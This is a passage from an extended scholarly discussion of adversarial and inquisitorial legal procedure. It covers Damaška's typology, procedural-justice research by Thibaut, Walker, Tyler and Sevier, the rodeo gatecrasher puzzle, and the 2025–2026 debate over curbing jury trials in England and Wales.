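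Some of Damaška's evidence was historical. English jurors who thought a punishment too severe could acquit a defendant they knew to be guilty, and nobody could overturn the verdict. Continental judges faced equally harsh laws, but they convicted the defendant and then imposed a milder "extraordinary punishment". Both practices spared people from execution, but only the English one required a false verdict. Damaška argued that common lawyers gradually came to accept that a trial may legitimately frustrate the criminal law as well as enforce it. Because they feared that officials would abuse their power, they were also more willing to tolerate rules that made convictions harder to obtain.

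Damaška pointed out that none of this makes continental verdicts more accurate. His best example is torture. Medieval continental judges could not convict on circumstantial evidence alone, a rule meant to protect the innocent. They therefore often needed confessions and tortured people to get them, which undoubtedly increased the number of false convictions. Two years before he criticised the North Carolina experiments, Damaška called research of that kind a more promising way to study accuracy than speculation by lawyers.

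### Two questions about officials and the state

In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), Damaška replaced the single contrast with two questions. The first is whether the officials who run the courts form a hierarchy or a body of equals. The second is whether people see justice as a way to resolve conflicts or to carry out government policy.

*Hierarchical* officials are permanent professionals, strictly ranked, who decide by technical standards. *Coordinate* officials, such as jurors, are amateurs who serve temporarily, hold roughly equal authority and apply the community's general sense of what is just. In his 1987 review of the book, *The Importance of Structures and Ideologies for the Administration of Justice*, the comparative lawyer Arthur von Mehren says that Damaška derives much of procedure from this difference. Hierarchical officials expect superiors to review their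 work thoroughly, so they keep a written file, and they can hear a case in instalments. They are suspicious of lawyers who talk to witnesses before the trial and of experts whom one side pays. Coordinate officials rely on a single concentrated trial with live witnesses. They leave most of the preparation to private people, and appeals matter less.

The rule against hearsay, or testimony about what somebody else said, illustrates this kind of explanation. The usual justification is that jurors would give such testimony too much weight. Koh (2008), in *Mirjan Damaška*, reports a different explanation. A continental court that hears a second-hand account usually has time to find the original speaker before the next hearing. A common-law jury hears everything at once and then decides, so it is more likely to rely on an account nobody has checked.

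Damaška's second question concerns the purpose of government. A *reactive* state provides a framework in which people pursue their own goals but has no programme of its own, and its courts act only when those people have a dispute. An *activist* state has a comprehensive theory of the good life and uses law to bring it about. Damaška's 1983 comment *Activism in Perspective* illustrates the difference with a rule that gives the inmates of an institution an hour's walk each day. In a reactive state the walk would be a right that an inmate could waive, whereas in an activist state it would serve a policy and officials could force the inmate to take it.

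The two questions yield four combinations, and the table gives a real example of each.

| | Courts resolve conflicts | Courts implement policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of officials | Civil procedure in continental Europe | Soviet criminal procedure |
| Body of equals | English and American civil procedure | English justices of the peace, who both investigated and judged |

One country can appear in more than one cell. In a continental contract case, a professional judge keeps a file and expects review by a higher court, but the dispute is still the parties' own. Soviet officials had the same kind of hierarchy, but they used the criminal process to carry out the state's programme. For the last and rarest combination, Damaška's modern example is the American federal judge who orders changes to a prison or school system and then supervises its management. The lawsuit may begin as a dispute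 between two sides, but the judge ends up carrying out a reform.

All four are ideal types in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, deliberately pure constructions that help people describe impure realities. Damaška insisted on using the extremes. In 1983 he complained that a colleague had contrasted the reactive state with a government that ran only some welfare programmes. He likened this to describing shades of café au lait by referring to milk but never to coffee. He also insisted on keeping his two questions separate. He thought Iran under the mullahs resembled an activist state run by decentralised amateurs. The American government had taken on many activist tasks since the 1930s while keeping much of its old, loosely organised officialdom.

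Von Mehren admired the book but thought it explained too much by structure and ideology. Every court has to avoid delay, for instance, whatever its officials believe. West German reforms of the 1970s let civil judges refuse evidence that a party had submitted late through gross negligence if hearing it would delay the case. The appeal court could not hear that evidence either, although German appeals normally allow new evidence. These rules sacrifice some accuracy for speed, which is odd in a hierarchical system, where thorough review is supposed to matter.

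He also suspected that the jury explained most of the features Damaška called coordinate. Jurors can't come back every few weeks, so the trial has to be concentrated into one continuous hearing. An appeal court can't rehear the facts without summoning a new jury, so appeals are limited. On this view, American lawyers prepare the evidence in advance largely because a jury has to hear it all at once. Von Mehren regarded the jury as a product of history that nobody chose out of attachment to coordinate values. His explanation is simpler than a theory that procedure expresses a view of the state, and it fits the unplanned history of the English trial better.

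### What follows for truth

An invented lawsuit shows what the second question implies. A leaking valve burns a factory worker, and she sues the company. The valve had been leaking for two weeks, but both sides tell the judge that it failed that morning. The company doesn't want to admit that it ignored the leak, nor the worker that she had walked past a warning sign every day.

If the court exists to resolve the parties' conflict, it has no reason to look further. The parties could have settled without telling a judge anything, so they can also limit the dispute to the points on which they disagree. When they disagree about a fact, the judge needs a way of deciding that treats them equally, and a fair contest provides one. She may get the fact wrong, but the mistake affects people who had a chance to prevent it. Once the conflict is over, there is little reason to reopen it. Damaška wrote,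 in a passage von Mehren quotes, that conflict-solving procedure is "indifferent to how it actually was".

If the court exists to make factories safe, the same agreement is useless. The company will replace a valve when the real fault lay in its inspections, and another worker will get burned. The judge therefore has to control the inquiry or make sure another official does. Damaška infers that activist officials will readily correct a factually wrong judgment but will be very reluctant to overturn a correct one over a breach of procedure.

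This second inference holds only for policies that depend on the facts. An activist state that wants to frighten its opponents can do so by convicting innocent people, which gives its judges a motive to invent facts. Damaška's extreme case of hierarchical, policy-implementing justice is the Chinese criminal process during the Cultural Revolution, which was not careful about finding facts.

The inference about conflict-solving is similarly limited, because it holds only if the consequences of a mistake stay with the parties. Mistakes often affect other people too, such as the next worker at the factory.

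### Party autonomy in two decided cases

English judges have stated the conflict-solving view openly. In *Air Canada v Secretary of State for Trade* (1983), airlines claimed that the minister had acted unlawfully in causing a steep rise in landing charges at Heathrow. They asked the court to inspect confidential government papers about the decision. The trial judge was willing to inspect them because he thought they would help him reach the truth, whichever side they favoured. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused because the airlines had not shown that the papers were likely to help their own case.

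Lord Wilberforce said that in a contest between two litigants the court's task is to do justice between them, with "no higher or additional duty to ascertain some independent truth". He acknowledged that a party sometimes withholds evidence, so a court may have to give a decision that everyone knows is not based on the whole truth, but he considered the decision just if it followed the law and the available evidence. This view is very close to Damaška's reactive ideal, but it suits the case badly, because the defendant was a minister and other people had an interest in whether he had used public power lawfully. Two of the five judges preferred a wider test, under which the papers could matter even if they did not favour the airlines, though they agreed that the airlines should lose.

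The U.S. Supreme Court protected a different part of party autonomy in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Robert McCoy faced the death penalty on charges of killing three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he had been in another state and that the police had framed him. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming, so he told the jurors that McCoy had committed the killings, hoping that candour would persuade them to spare his client's life. McCoy protested in court. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death.

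The justices ordered a new trial by six votes to three. They held that a lawyer may choose which witnesses to call and which arguments to make, but the client decides whether the aim of the defence is to maintain innocence. McCoy did not have to show that the jury would otherwise have reached a different verdict. The dissenting justices thought the lawyer had behaved reasonably in an almost impossible position, and pointed out that he had admitted McCoy committed the killings but denied that McCoy had the intent required for first-degree murder.

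The lawyer's account may well have been more accurate, and the majority did not claim otherwise. They relied on the client's authority over his own defence. The disagreement would matter much less in Damaška's inquiry model, because the court would have to examine the killings whatever the lawyer conceded. In a contest, there is no reason to test one side's case on a point the other side has conceded. The ruling therefore protects accuracy only when the client is innocent and his lawyer does not believe him, but the justices would have ordered the new trial for a guilty client too.

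### Italy, Germany and the international courts

If procedure depends on how officials are organised and what they think justice is for, a country that imports another's rules without changing its officials should end up with a different procedure. Damaška, in a remark Koh repeats, compared this to a musical score, which sounds different when other players perform it on other instruments.

Italy tried the experiment with a code of criminal procedure that Parliament adopted in 1988. Weigend's *Is the Criminal Process About Truth?* (2003) describes how it was supposed to work. The prosecutor investigates before the trial, but the trial judges do not see what the prosecutor has collected, and the parties present the evidence afresh. The designers hoped to combine a neutral investigation with a partisan test of its results. But the code let the judges ask further questions and call further evidence.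 It also contained narrow exceptions for admitting records of earlier interrogations, and the courts read these exceptions broadly.

Weigend warns that such a mixture can combine the faults of both systems. If transcripts from the investigation are freely admitted, officials have settled the main questions before the trial begins, and the advocates are there mostly for show. Excluding the transcripts may deprive the court of reliable information that nobody can reproduce at trial.

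Italian judges objected to losing control of the facts. In 1992 the Constitutional Court struck down limits on the use of earlier statements, reasoning that the search for truth remained the primary purpose of a criminal trial. Damaška's account would predict this of career judges in a hierarchical system. Parliament overruled the judges in 1999 by amending the constitution to require that the parties contest evidence in court as it is produced. The typology explains the judges' resistance well, but it is less helpful in explaining why a country with the same officials twice voted for adversarial trials.

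Germany is a harder case for Damaška because the change came from the officials themselves. The German code makes the trial court responsible for gathering all the evidence it needs to establish the truth. But in the 1970s and 1980s, judges and lawyers began to trade confessions for lighter sentences. Weigend thinks this cannot be reconciled with the inquisitorial idea of truth. A judge who accepts what the parties propose has given up the duty to establish the facts independently. If sentences are supposed to reflect what happened, even a bargain over the sentence alone is a bargain about the facts.

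In 2009 the German legislature permitted agreements about sentences but declared that the court's duty to investigate still applied. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute in 2013, while finding that judges and lawyers often ignored its limits. So German officials still declared inquiry to be the aim of a trial, but they settled many cases by agreement. Von Mehren's point about delay explains this better than a change in anyone's view of the state. Busy courts of every type have a reason to prefer short trials, and a defendant's confession shortens a trial.

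The international criminal courts have no state behind them. *Damaška and the faces of international criminal justice* (2008) applies the typology to these courts, including the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Their officials are partly hierarchical and partly coordinate. Human rights treaties don't indicate whether such a court should hold a contest or an inquiry and, according to the article, neither does the empirical evidence, so the choice has to depend on the court's purpose.

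International courts share with national courts the aim of punishing the guilty, which favours neither model. But they also have aims of their own, which require as accurate a historical account of the crimes as circumstances allow. *Damaška and the faces of international criminal justice* concludes that an official, judge-led inquiry serves these aims better. That follows if such an inquiry produces the more accurate history, but the article finds no decisive evidence on whether it does. The Yugoslav tribunal mixed the two models without making clear what place these aims had in its procedure, so it is hard to tell whether the mixture succeeded.

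### Langbein and the German civil judge

Before writing a history of the English trial that blamed partisan lawyers for hiding the truth, Langbein described an alternative in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). In an ordinary German civil suit, the lawyers set out their clients' claims, attach the important documents and name possible witnesses. The judge reads this, picks the issue most likely to decide the case and takes evidence on it first, which may make evidence on the other issues unnecessary. She also leads the questioning, as in a German criminal trial. Lawyers rarely discuss testimony with witnesses in advance, and the court chooses the expert.

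Langbein argued that this arrangement removes most of the opportunities for coaching witnesses and hiring partisan experts, while leaving lawyers free to argue vigorously about what the evidence means. It also poses a problem for Damaška's derivation. According to von Mehren, Damaška wrote that a conflict-solving court gives the parties control over what is in dispute and then lets them "take full charge of proving the facts". German civil courts, which Damaška classes as conflict-solving, give the parties only the first kind of control. The parties decide whether to sue, what to claim and what to admit, but the judge does much of the fact-finding on the rest. A country can respect party autonomy without relying on partisans to produce the evidence, so anyone who defends partisan evidence needs an argument beyond party autonomy.

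The strength of Langbein's case depends on the judge. Fuller and Randall had warned that anyone who directs an inquiry may turn a working guess into a conclusion, and a judge who chooses which issue to pursue first has an early chance to do so. Damaška had noted in 1973 that continental civil procedure has fewer and weaker devices for discovering facts than American civil procedure, and that the reverse is true in criminal cases. An American litigant can force an opponent to hand over many documents before trial, for example, while a German litigant has much less power to do this. The German judge may get a less distorted picture of a smaller body of evidence.

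Ronald Allen and three colleagues replied to Langbein in 1988 with an article whose subtitle is a plea for "more details and fewer generalities in comparative scholarship". Neither side had measured how accurate German and American judgments were.

### Can a court settle a conflict without the truth?

The dispute between supporters of the two models may be narrower than it looks. Jackson (1988), in *Theories of Truth Finding in Criminal Procedure*, argues that both sides share the empiricist theory of knowledge that underlies the classic scientific method, and that philosophers increasingly question this theory. He proposes a *dialectic* approach instead, in which everyone in the trial, including the decision-maker, would count as an investigator and have to justify their methods as the inquiry went along. Prosecution and defence would have to engage with each other earlier than either existing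 system requires. This approach would expose a lawyer's decision not to look for a witness, or a judge's decision not to ask about one, while there was still time to correct it. Jackson would still require reasons for every finding of fact, so his approach does not treat all accounts as equally good.

Some writers had gone further and doubted whether courts can know what happened at all. Damaška (1998) answered them in *Truth in Adjudication* by defending the ordinary idea that a statement is true if it corresponds to what happened. Courts assume that the truth is in principle discoverable and that a just decision requires accurate findings, and he thought the gap between this assumption and fashionable theory was growing. His earlier claim that common-law courts put other values first therefore did not depend on doubts about truth itself.

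In a passage Weigend cites, Damaška suggests that the adversarial method encourages such doubts, because when each side presents its case in the most favourable light, the facts look harder to establish than they may be. This fits the 1973 experiment at North Carolina, in which pairs of partisan students made lopsided cases look closer than they were. The effect could also sustain itself, since lawyers who spend their careers in such trials may conclude that the truth is elusive and then object less to a procedure that offers only a fair contest.

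Weigend thinks both models have failed at finding the truth. The adversarial model assumes that each side holds part of the truth, wants to bring it out and has an equal chance to do so. But in many criminal cases, Weigend argues, the prosecution is right and the defence tries to obscure the facts, and most defendants can't match the state's resources. The inquisitorial judge has the right motive, but without torture he is left "with empty hands" when the people who know what happened refuse to speak. German law lets defendants stay silent and excuses relatives, doctors and others from testifying. Weigend expects both systems to end up with similar half-truths.

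Weigend is harsher on juries, which he says are not designed to find the truth and don't find it. They hear less evidence because the rules exclude material they might misuse, and they give no reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can check their reasoning. German judges must explain in writing how the evidence led to the verdict, and a higher court can review the explanation. Weigend admits that his argument about juries is theoretical and that data are hard to get.

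He agrees with the view Damaška ascribes to the reactive state, that the purpose of a criminal trial is to resolve a conflict, with truth as a means. But he denies that this leaves the parties free to choose the facts. He imagines a court that declares that a man took no part in a murder, then convicts him of it because the prosecution and defence have agreed on that result. The conviction would settle nothing, because the victim's family would not accept it and the public would still have a murderer to fear. In his view, American law comes uncomfortably close to this by allowing some defendants to plead guilty while maintaining their innocence.

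If Weigend is right, resolving a conflict requires more truth than Damaška's pure type suggests, at least when the conflict involves people outside the courtroom. The factory worker and her employer can leave the valve's history unexamined and both be satisfied, but a murder trial can't end that way. Weigend argues that it needs a visible and honest effort to collect the facts, whether by officials or partisans, and a rationally defensible verdict. He predicts that people who see such an effort will mostly accept the result as just, but he offers no data to support this.

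## Fairness and public acceptance as aims, 1975 to 2026

Starting in the early 1970s, alongside their experiments on evidence, Thibaut and Walker asked people which procedures they preferred and which they thought fair. People on both sides of a dispute tended to prefer adversarial trials, which gave such trials a defence that does not depend on accuracy.

### What people preferred in the laboratory

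Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments in a 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*. In one experiment, participants were accused of business espionage in an invented case. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each participant went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial, heard a verdict and then rated the procedure. According to Diamond and Zeisel's review of the book, both participants and observers favoured the adversarial trial.

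Americans might prefer the adversarial procedure only because they know it, so the team also offered students in England, France and Germany a choice of procedures. All the groups preferred the adversarial one, which Diamond and Zeisel found impressive in countries that do not use it. In *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020), however, the law professor Justin Sevier cites a comparison in which Americans thought the adversarial system fairer and Dutch participants thought the inquisitorial system fairer. He also cites research that found people judge inquisitorial procedure just as fair if they believe officials carry it out reasonably.

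Another experiment was based on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that principles are just if people would choose them without knowing how they would benefit. Some students chose a procedure after learning which side of the dispute they were on, and others chose before they knew. Both groups preferred the adversarial procedure, so its appeal does not seem to come only from people who want to hide a weak case.

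Thibaut and Walker then tested what people liked about adversarial procedure. They varied whether there were two lawyers or one, whether the lawyer worked for the client or the judge, and whether the client chose the lawyer. Each feature added about the same amount to participants' satisfaction, but only the second lawyer made a difference to observers. The researchers also expected a very active judge to make participants feel less in control, but the judge's activity had no effect on how just participants thought the procedure was. This suggests that people might also accept as just the judge-led German civil procedure that Langbein admired.

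In the earliest experiments in the book, people whose interests were directly opposed preferred to let a third party decide, especially when time was short. Diamond and Zeisel objected that the rules of these experiments forbade compromise, although most real lawsuits end in one. They also wondered whether college students are less willing than other people to hand power to an official. Still, the experiments together suggest that people in a serious conflict will let somebody else decide it but want to present their own side.

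### The 1978 theory of truth and fair shares

In 1978 Thibaut and Walker turned these findings into a general account, "A Theory of Procedure". The background was a campaign by American scientists for a "science court" to settle the factual questions behind public policy disputes. President Ford's administration set up a task force, which held a public hearing on the idea in Leesburg, Virginia, in 1976. Some critics there feared that cross-examination would add expense and make it harder to establish scientific facts. The plan lost its political support when Ford left office.

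Thibaut and Walker thought the right procedure depends on the kind of dispute. In a *cognitive conflict*, everybody gains from the correct answer, as when two engineers disagree about whether a bridge they both have to cross will carry a lorry. In a *conflict of interest*, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two sisters divide an estate. Cognitive conflicts are mainly about truth, while conflicts of interest are mainly about justice, by which Thibaut and Walker meant a fair division reached by a fair process.

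They also distinguished *decision control*, the power to determine the result, from *process control*, the power to develop and select the information the decision will be based on. An inquisitorial judge has both. In an adversarial trial, the judge or jury keeps decision control, but the parties have much of the process control.

Thibaut and Walker wanted a neutral decision-maker to have both kinds of control when the question was one of truth. One person following a single plan can look for the evidence the inquiry needs and keep track of what has been found. Dividing something fairly, by contrast, requires knowing each side's circumstances. If two sisters are dividing their mother's estate, and one nursed her for ten years while the other lent her money, each knows her own contribution best and will want to explain it in full. Her account will be biased, but Thibaut and Walker accepted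 this so that each side could present its circumstances from its own point of view.

They concluded that scientific disputes belong before an investigating body, and lawsuits and prosecutions before an adversarial court. For the rare disputes that are of both kinds, they proposed two stages, the first to establish the facts and the second to divide the gains and losses. Their 1972 experiment had seemed to show that adversarial procedure improves accuracy, so they conceded a good deal to Frankel by now recommending an investigating body wherever truth is the main object.

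The weak point is the claim that all legal cases are conflicts of interest. Thibaut and Walker included disputes over who committed a crime, because the prosecutor and the defendant want incompatible results. But they classified disputes by what the parties want, and a court also has to consider what it needs to know. Suppose Luke and Daniel, the brothers in the robbery described earlier, each accused the other. Their interests would be completely opposed, but the court could not divide the punishment fairly without finding out which of them did it. Sevier similarly argues that the central question in a "whodunit" murder trial is as factual as the temperature at which dry ice turns to gas.

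Thibaut and Walker's partial answer was that facts found in science guide later conduct, while facts found in court generally stop mattering once the court has divided the outcomes between the parties. This is plausible for the sisters' estate but hard to believe for a robbery, because a wrong verdict leaves the robber free to rob another shop.

### Tyler on why people obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler moved the research from invented cases to people's real dealings with the law. For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and reached 804 of them again a year later. They asked residents how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. They also asked whether residents thought breaking these laws was wrong and whether they felt obliged to obey the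 police and the courts.

People who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, even when Tyler allowed for their other answers. Fear of getting caught explained much less. The second interview let him compare people's views before and after an encounter with the police or a court. Those views depended more on whether people thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether the result had gone their way. The design is limited because people were describing their own lawbreaking to a stranger, and because many of the encounters were with police officers, which is quite different from losing a lawsuit.

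Tyler and Allan Lind, from the North Carolina team, also disagreed with Thibaut and Walker about why people want to be heard. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that presenting your own case helps you get a fair result. In Tyler and Lind's *group-value model*, a respectful hearing also shows people that the authorities regard them as full members of the community. Sevier cites evidence that people value the chance to speak even when they know it cannot change the outcome, which favours the group-value model.

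None of this favours adversarial trials in particular. Tyler and Meares (2014) state that people decide whether to accept a decision mainly by whether they see the procedure as fair. They separate this judgement from formal features such as whether the trial is adversarial or inquisitorial. A German judge who listens patiently could therefore earn more acceptance than an American judge who is rude to both sides.

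A procedure can also feel fair and still be inaccurate. If people value speaking even when it makes no difference, a judge could let everyone speak, decide by a secret coin toss and still receive good ratings. Participants in North Carolina liked the arrangement with two loyal lawyers, but it was also the one that made lopsided evidence look more balanced than it was, and litigants in such a case would have no way of noticing.

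People may use fair treatment as a clue to whether the court has found the truth, since they usually can't check the verdict itself. In *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, Tyler and Sevier (2014) used a national survey to test whether courts gain legitimacy by establishing the truth and punishing justly, or through procedures people see as fair. The results supported the explanation based on procedure. But even if people do treat fairness as a clue to the truth, a survey can't establish whether the clue is reliable. To test that, researchers would need cases where the truth is known independently of the verdict.

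Accuracy may still matter to acceptance in the long run. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, Bowers and Robinson compare research on fair procedure with research on what they call moral credibility, which a legal system gains by punishing people according to the community's sense of who deserves it. They think fair procedure and moral credibility usually support each other but occasionally conflict. The discovery that an innocent person has spent years in prison would seriously damage moral credibility. So a court that cared only about public acceptance would still have a reason to avoid mistakes, at least those that people are likely to discover.

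### Sevier's tests of the theory

In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) examined whether the public shares Thibaut and Walker's view of what adversarial and inquisitorial procedures are good at. Sevier reported that people expected an adversarial system to produce more justice than truth, and an inquisitorial system to produce more truth than justice. They also expected less truth from the adversarial system than from the inquisitorial one. These expectations held for both civil and criminal disputes.

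A second study in the same article is more troubling for anyone who defends adversarial trials on the ground that losers accept them. Litigants' views of the truth and justice that the adversarial system produced depended heavily on the result, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not. A party who feels heard but loses may therefore think less of the procedure afterwards, and losers are the people whose acceptance courts most need.

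Sevier's 2020 article contains three further experiments, with 300, 198 and 339 American adults whom he recruited online and paid a dollar each. In the first, people read about a driver accused of hitting a child on a rainy night. In one version the driver denied being at the wheel, and in the other he admitted it but denied driving carelessly. Some people read about the stage of the trial that decides liability, and others about the stage that decides punishment or compensation. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the proceeding aimed at truth and how far it aimed at justice.

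The second experiment described a woman who sued a drug company over an antibiotic that she said had made her ill. Half the participants read that the parties called and cross-examined the witnesses, and the other half read that the judge did nearly all of this. The third experiment used the driver's case again and had participants choose between the two procedures.

The table gives the main results. *Partial eta squared* measures effect size. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that a difference accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors.

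| Study | What people rated or chose | Results | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aim is truth | Identity dispute 5.10, carelessness dispute 4.51 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Aim is justice | Identity dispute 5.12, carelessness dispute 5.46 | 0.02 |
| 1 | Aim is truth | Liability stage 5.46, punishment stage 4.14 | 0.18 |
| 1 | Aim is justice | Liability stage 4.91, punishment stage 5.69 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Procedure produces truth | Adversarial 4.62, inquisitorial 5.13 | 0.03 |
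| 2 | Procedure produces justice | Adversarial 5.08, inquisitorial 3.67 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Court is legitimate | Adversarial 4.97, inquisitorial 4.98 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Chose the adversarial procedure | Identity dispute 44.8%, carelessness dispute 67.0% | 0.22 |

People in Sevier's study gave truth and justice almost the same rating in the identity dispute (5.10 and 5.12), so his averages don't support his conclusion that people see "whodunit" cases as much more concerned with truth than with justice. The averages do show that truth mattered more in that dispute than in the one about carelessness. The stage of the trial made a bigger difference than the kind of dispute.

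In the second study, people considered the two procedures equally legitimate, but for different reasons. When the judge called the witnesses, people found them more credible and therefore expected more accurate findings, which increased the court's legitimacy in their eyes. The adversarial procedure gained legitimacy because people thought it gave the parties more control and respect. Sevier found that this perception of justice affected legitimacy more strongly than expected accuracy did.

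The design of the comparison created part of the adversarial advantage. One question was how much control the procedure gives the parties, and people had already been told that parties in the inquisitorial version could ask only minor questions. The 1.41-point gap in perceived justice might well shrink if the inquisitorial version resembled a German trial.

Sevier's third study gave only weak support to inquisitorial procedure, even when identity was the only question. A bare majority chose it, and the average rating of preference strength was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. People clearly preferred adversarial procedure for judging carelessness. Sevier infers that courts become more legitimate when the procedure suits the dispute, but in this study he asked people which procedure they preferred, not whether they would accept its decisions.

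### Nesson and the gatecrashers

Tyler and Sevier studied how people see procedures, while the law professor Charles Nesson wrote about how people understand verdicts. In "The Evidence or the Event?", a 1985 article in the Harvard Law Review, he argued that courts try to produce verdicts that the public will take as statements about what happened.

Nesson thought the law can shape conduct properly only if the public takes a guilty verdict to mean that the defendant committed the crime. When a jury convicts a man of burglary, people then learn that burglars go to prison. If they took the verdict to mean only that the evidence against him was strong enough, they would learn that burglars should be careful about leaving evidence. This helps explain why courts accept a jury's verdict without reasons and seldom examine how the jury reached it. Weigend objected to juries giving no reasons, but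 in Nesson's view the practice is useful because a list of reasons would remind people of the doubts.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle that seems to support Nesson. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but the organisers sold only 499 tickets. The other 501 people climbed over the fence. Nobody recorded who paid, and the tickets had no stubs. The organisers sue one spectator, Anna, for the price of admission. The probability that she entered without paying is 50.1 per cent. That just meets the civil standard of proof, so Anna should lose, and so should each of the other 999 spectators.

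Few lawyers think a court would or should decide this way. Yet a court that only wanted to minimise the number of wrong verdicts would hold everybody liable, because that would wrong the 499 people who had paid, while dismissing every claim would wrongly excuse the 501 who hadn't. If tickets cost £10, the organisers would collect £10,000 from the lawsuits on top of the £4,990 they took at the gate, for an event that could have earned £10,000 at most. The court could prevent this windfall by ordering every spectator to pay £5.01. The organisers would then receive exactly what they were owed, but every spectator would pay the wrong amount, since each owed either £10 or nothing.

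Nesson's explanation is that the public could not take a verdict against Anna as a statement about what she did, because everyone would know that the court had no idea and had only calculated a probability from the crowd. An eyewitness who thinks she saw Anna on the fence may be little more reliable than that calculation, but a jury that believes the witness can announce that Anna climbed it, and people can accept this as a finding about an event.

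The rival explanation concerns the evidence itself. The ticket count would have been practically the same whether or not Anna had paid, so anything the court can infer from it about her applies equally to everyone else. But the eyewitness would probably not have described Anna climbing the fence if she had walked in through the gate with a ticket. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed a well-known version of this idea and called evidence *sensitive* when it depends in this way on what the person did.

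The numbers in the standard puzzle are slightly awkward for this account. If Anna was a gatecrasher and had bought a ticket instead, the organisers would have sold 500, the probability would have fallen to exactly 50 per cent, and the claim would have failed. But this happens only because the puzzle uses a figure so close to the threshold. With 400 tickets sold, one more sale would leave the probability against her at 59.9 per cent, and most people still think it would be wrong to hold her liable.

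Enoch and his colleagues connect sensitivity to incentives. If courts decided these cases by the attendance figures, Anna would lose whether or not she had paid, so she would have little reason to buy a ticket. This resembles Posner's argument that punishing people at random deters nobody. Sensitivity also explains why courts can accept a DNA match, although laboratories express its strength as a number. If somebody else had left the blood, the test would very probably not have matched the accused.

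In experiments, people treat the two kinds of evidence differently, as both explanations predict. In a study the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, people judged whether a particular company's bus had caused an accident. They put the probability at about 80 per cent whether they had traffic statistics or a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time, but far fewer would hold the company liable on the statistics alone than on the witness's testimony.

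Nesson assumes that the public would reject a verdict based on the ticket count, but he needs a reason why it would. Sensitivity supplies a good one, and it makes the refusal to hold Anna liable reasonable even if nobody outside the courtroom hears of the case. Nesson's account explains more about how courts present their decisions, such as why jurors need not give reasons. It also implies, uncomfortably, that a court that wants people to believe its verdicts has a motive to hide its doubts.

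### Jury trials in England and Wales

A recent dispute shows how these aims enter into legislation. In November 2025 David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, proposed trying many more criminal cases in England and Wales without a jury. Under the version that went to Parliament, described in LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials*, juries would have remained for the most serious crimes, such as murder and rape, and for middle-ranking offences likely to bring more than three years in prison. A single Crown Court judge would have heard the rest. The two sides would still have presented the evidence, so these trials would have stayed adversarial, but the judge would have decided the facts instead of a jury.

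MPs backed the plan at its first Commons vote in 2026, but lawyers and some Labour MPs opposed it. By October, Andy Burnham was the new prime minister and Alex Norris the new Justice Secretary, and Norris dropped most of the plan. Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026) reports that under the revised plan judges will still sit alone in long, technical fraud and financial cases. Magistrates, who try less serious cases without a jury, will be able to pass longer sentences. Defendants will lose the right to insist on a jury for middle-ranking offences, and the courts will decide where to try those cases.

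None of this was yet law on 9 October 2026. The House of Commons Justice Committee reported that the government intended to amend the Courts and Tribunals Bill to remove the provisions for a new judge-only division of the Crown Court. The bill's remaining Commons stages were due on 13 October, after which it would go to the House of Lords. The existing rights to a jury continue until Parliament passes the bill and ministers bring it into force.

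Accuracy had a small place in the argument. The Jury Alliance's *No Juries, No Justice*, a campaign site, claims that juries protect people from biased judges and unfair prosecutions, which would mean fewer wrongful convictions. It also claims that no jury will convict someone under an unjust law. This second claim values juries for acquitting people who did what the law forbids, not for getting the facts right. Supporters of judge-only trials could reply that a judge gives reasons which an appeal court can check, and that witnesses forget things while a case waits. Settling the matter would require comparing how often judges and juries get the facts wrong, and neither side based its case on such a comparison.

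The Justice Committee feared that longer sentences in the magistrates' courts would leave more defendants facing charges without a lawyer, and asked the government to clarify who would qualify for legal aid. Unrepresented defendants may struggle to test the prosecution's evidence, so verdicts could be less accurate.

The government's main argument for judge-only trials was the delay in hearing cases. At the end of June 2026, the Crown Court had 80,829 cases outstanding, nearly twice as many as in 2020, and almost a third had been waiting for a year or more. Lammy said that victims faced "agonising delays". But the Justice Committee concluded in June that the government should have produced firmer evidence that these trials would save time. Norris argued that dropping judge-only trials would allow work on the backlog to start sooner, because the courts would need less reorganisation.

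Opponents say that the revised plan will move the backlog of cases to the magistrates' courts. The government wants 21,000 magistrates by 2029, up from about 15,000 in 2025. The committee called this target unrealistic, but ministers replied that they were on course, citing 655 appointments between April and June 2026, compared with 384 in the same months of 2025.

The strongest objections to the original plan, and several to the revised one, concerned public confidence. Kirsty Brimelow, who chairs the barristers' professional body, told Barrister Magazine that women, older people, and Black and mixed-race defendants choose jury trial more often than others. She warned that removing the choice could deepen distrust among minorities. Thibaut and Walker found that people value choosing their own lawyer. It is plausible that people also value choosing who judges them, although nobody in those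 experiments chose between a jury and a magistrate.

Research on public confidence in juries is too old and too narrow for the debate. In *The Basis of Citizens' Perceptions of the Criminal Jury*, MacCoun and Tyler (1988) surveyed 130 adults by telephone about juries of six or twelve people, deciding unanimously or by majority. The survey compared only types of jury, so it doesn't show how the public would respond to a judge sitting alone. Long waits may damage confidence too, particularly among victims. Norris cited "the strength of feeling" about the proposals when he explained his decision.

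## Wrongful convictions and the limits on reopening them, 1989 to 2026

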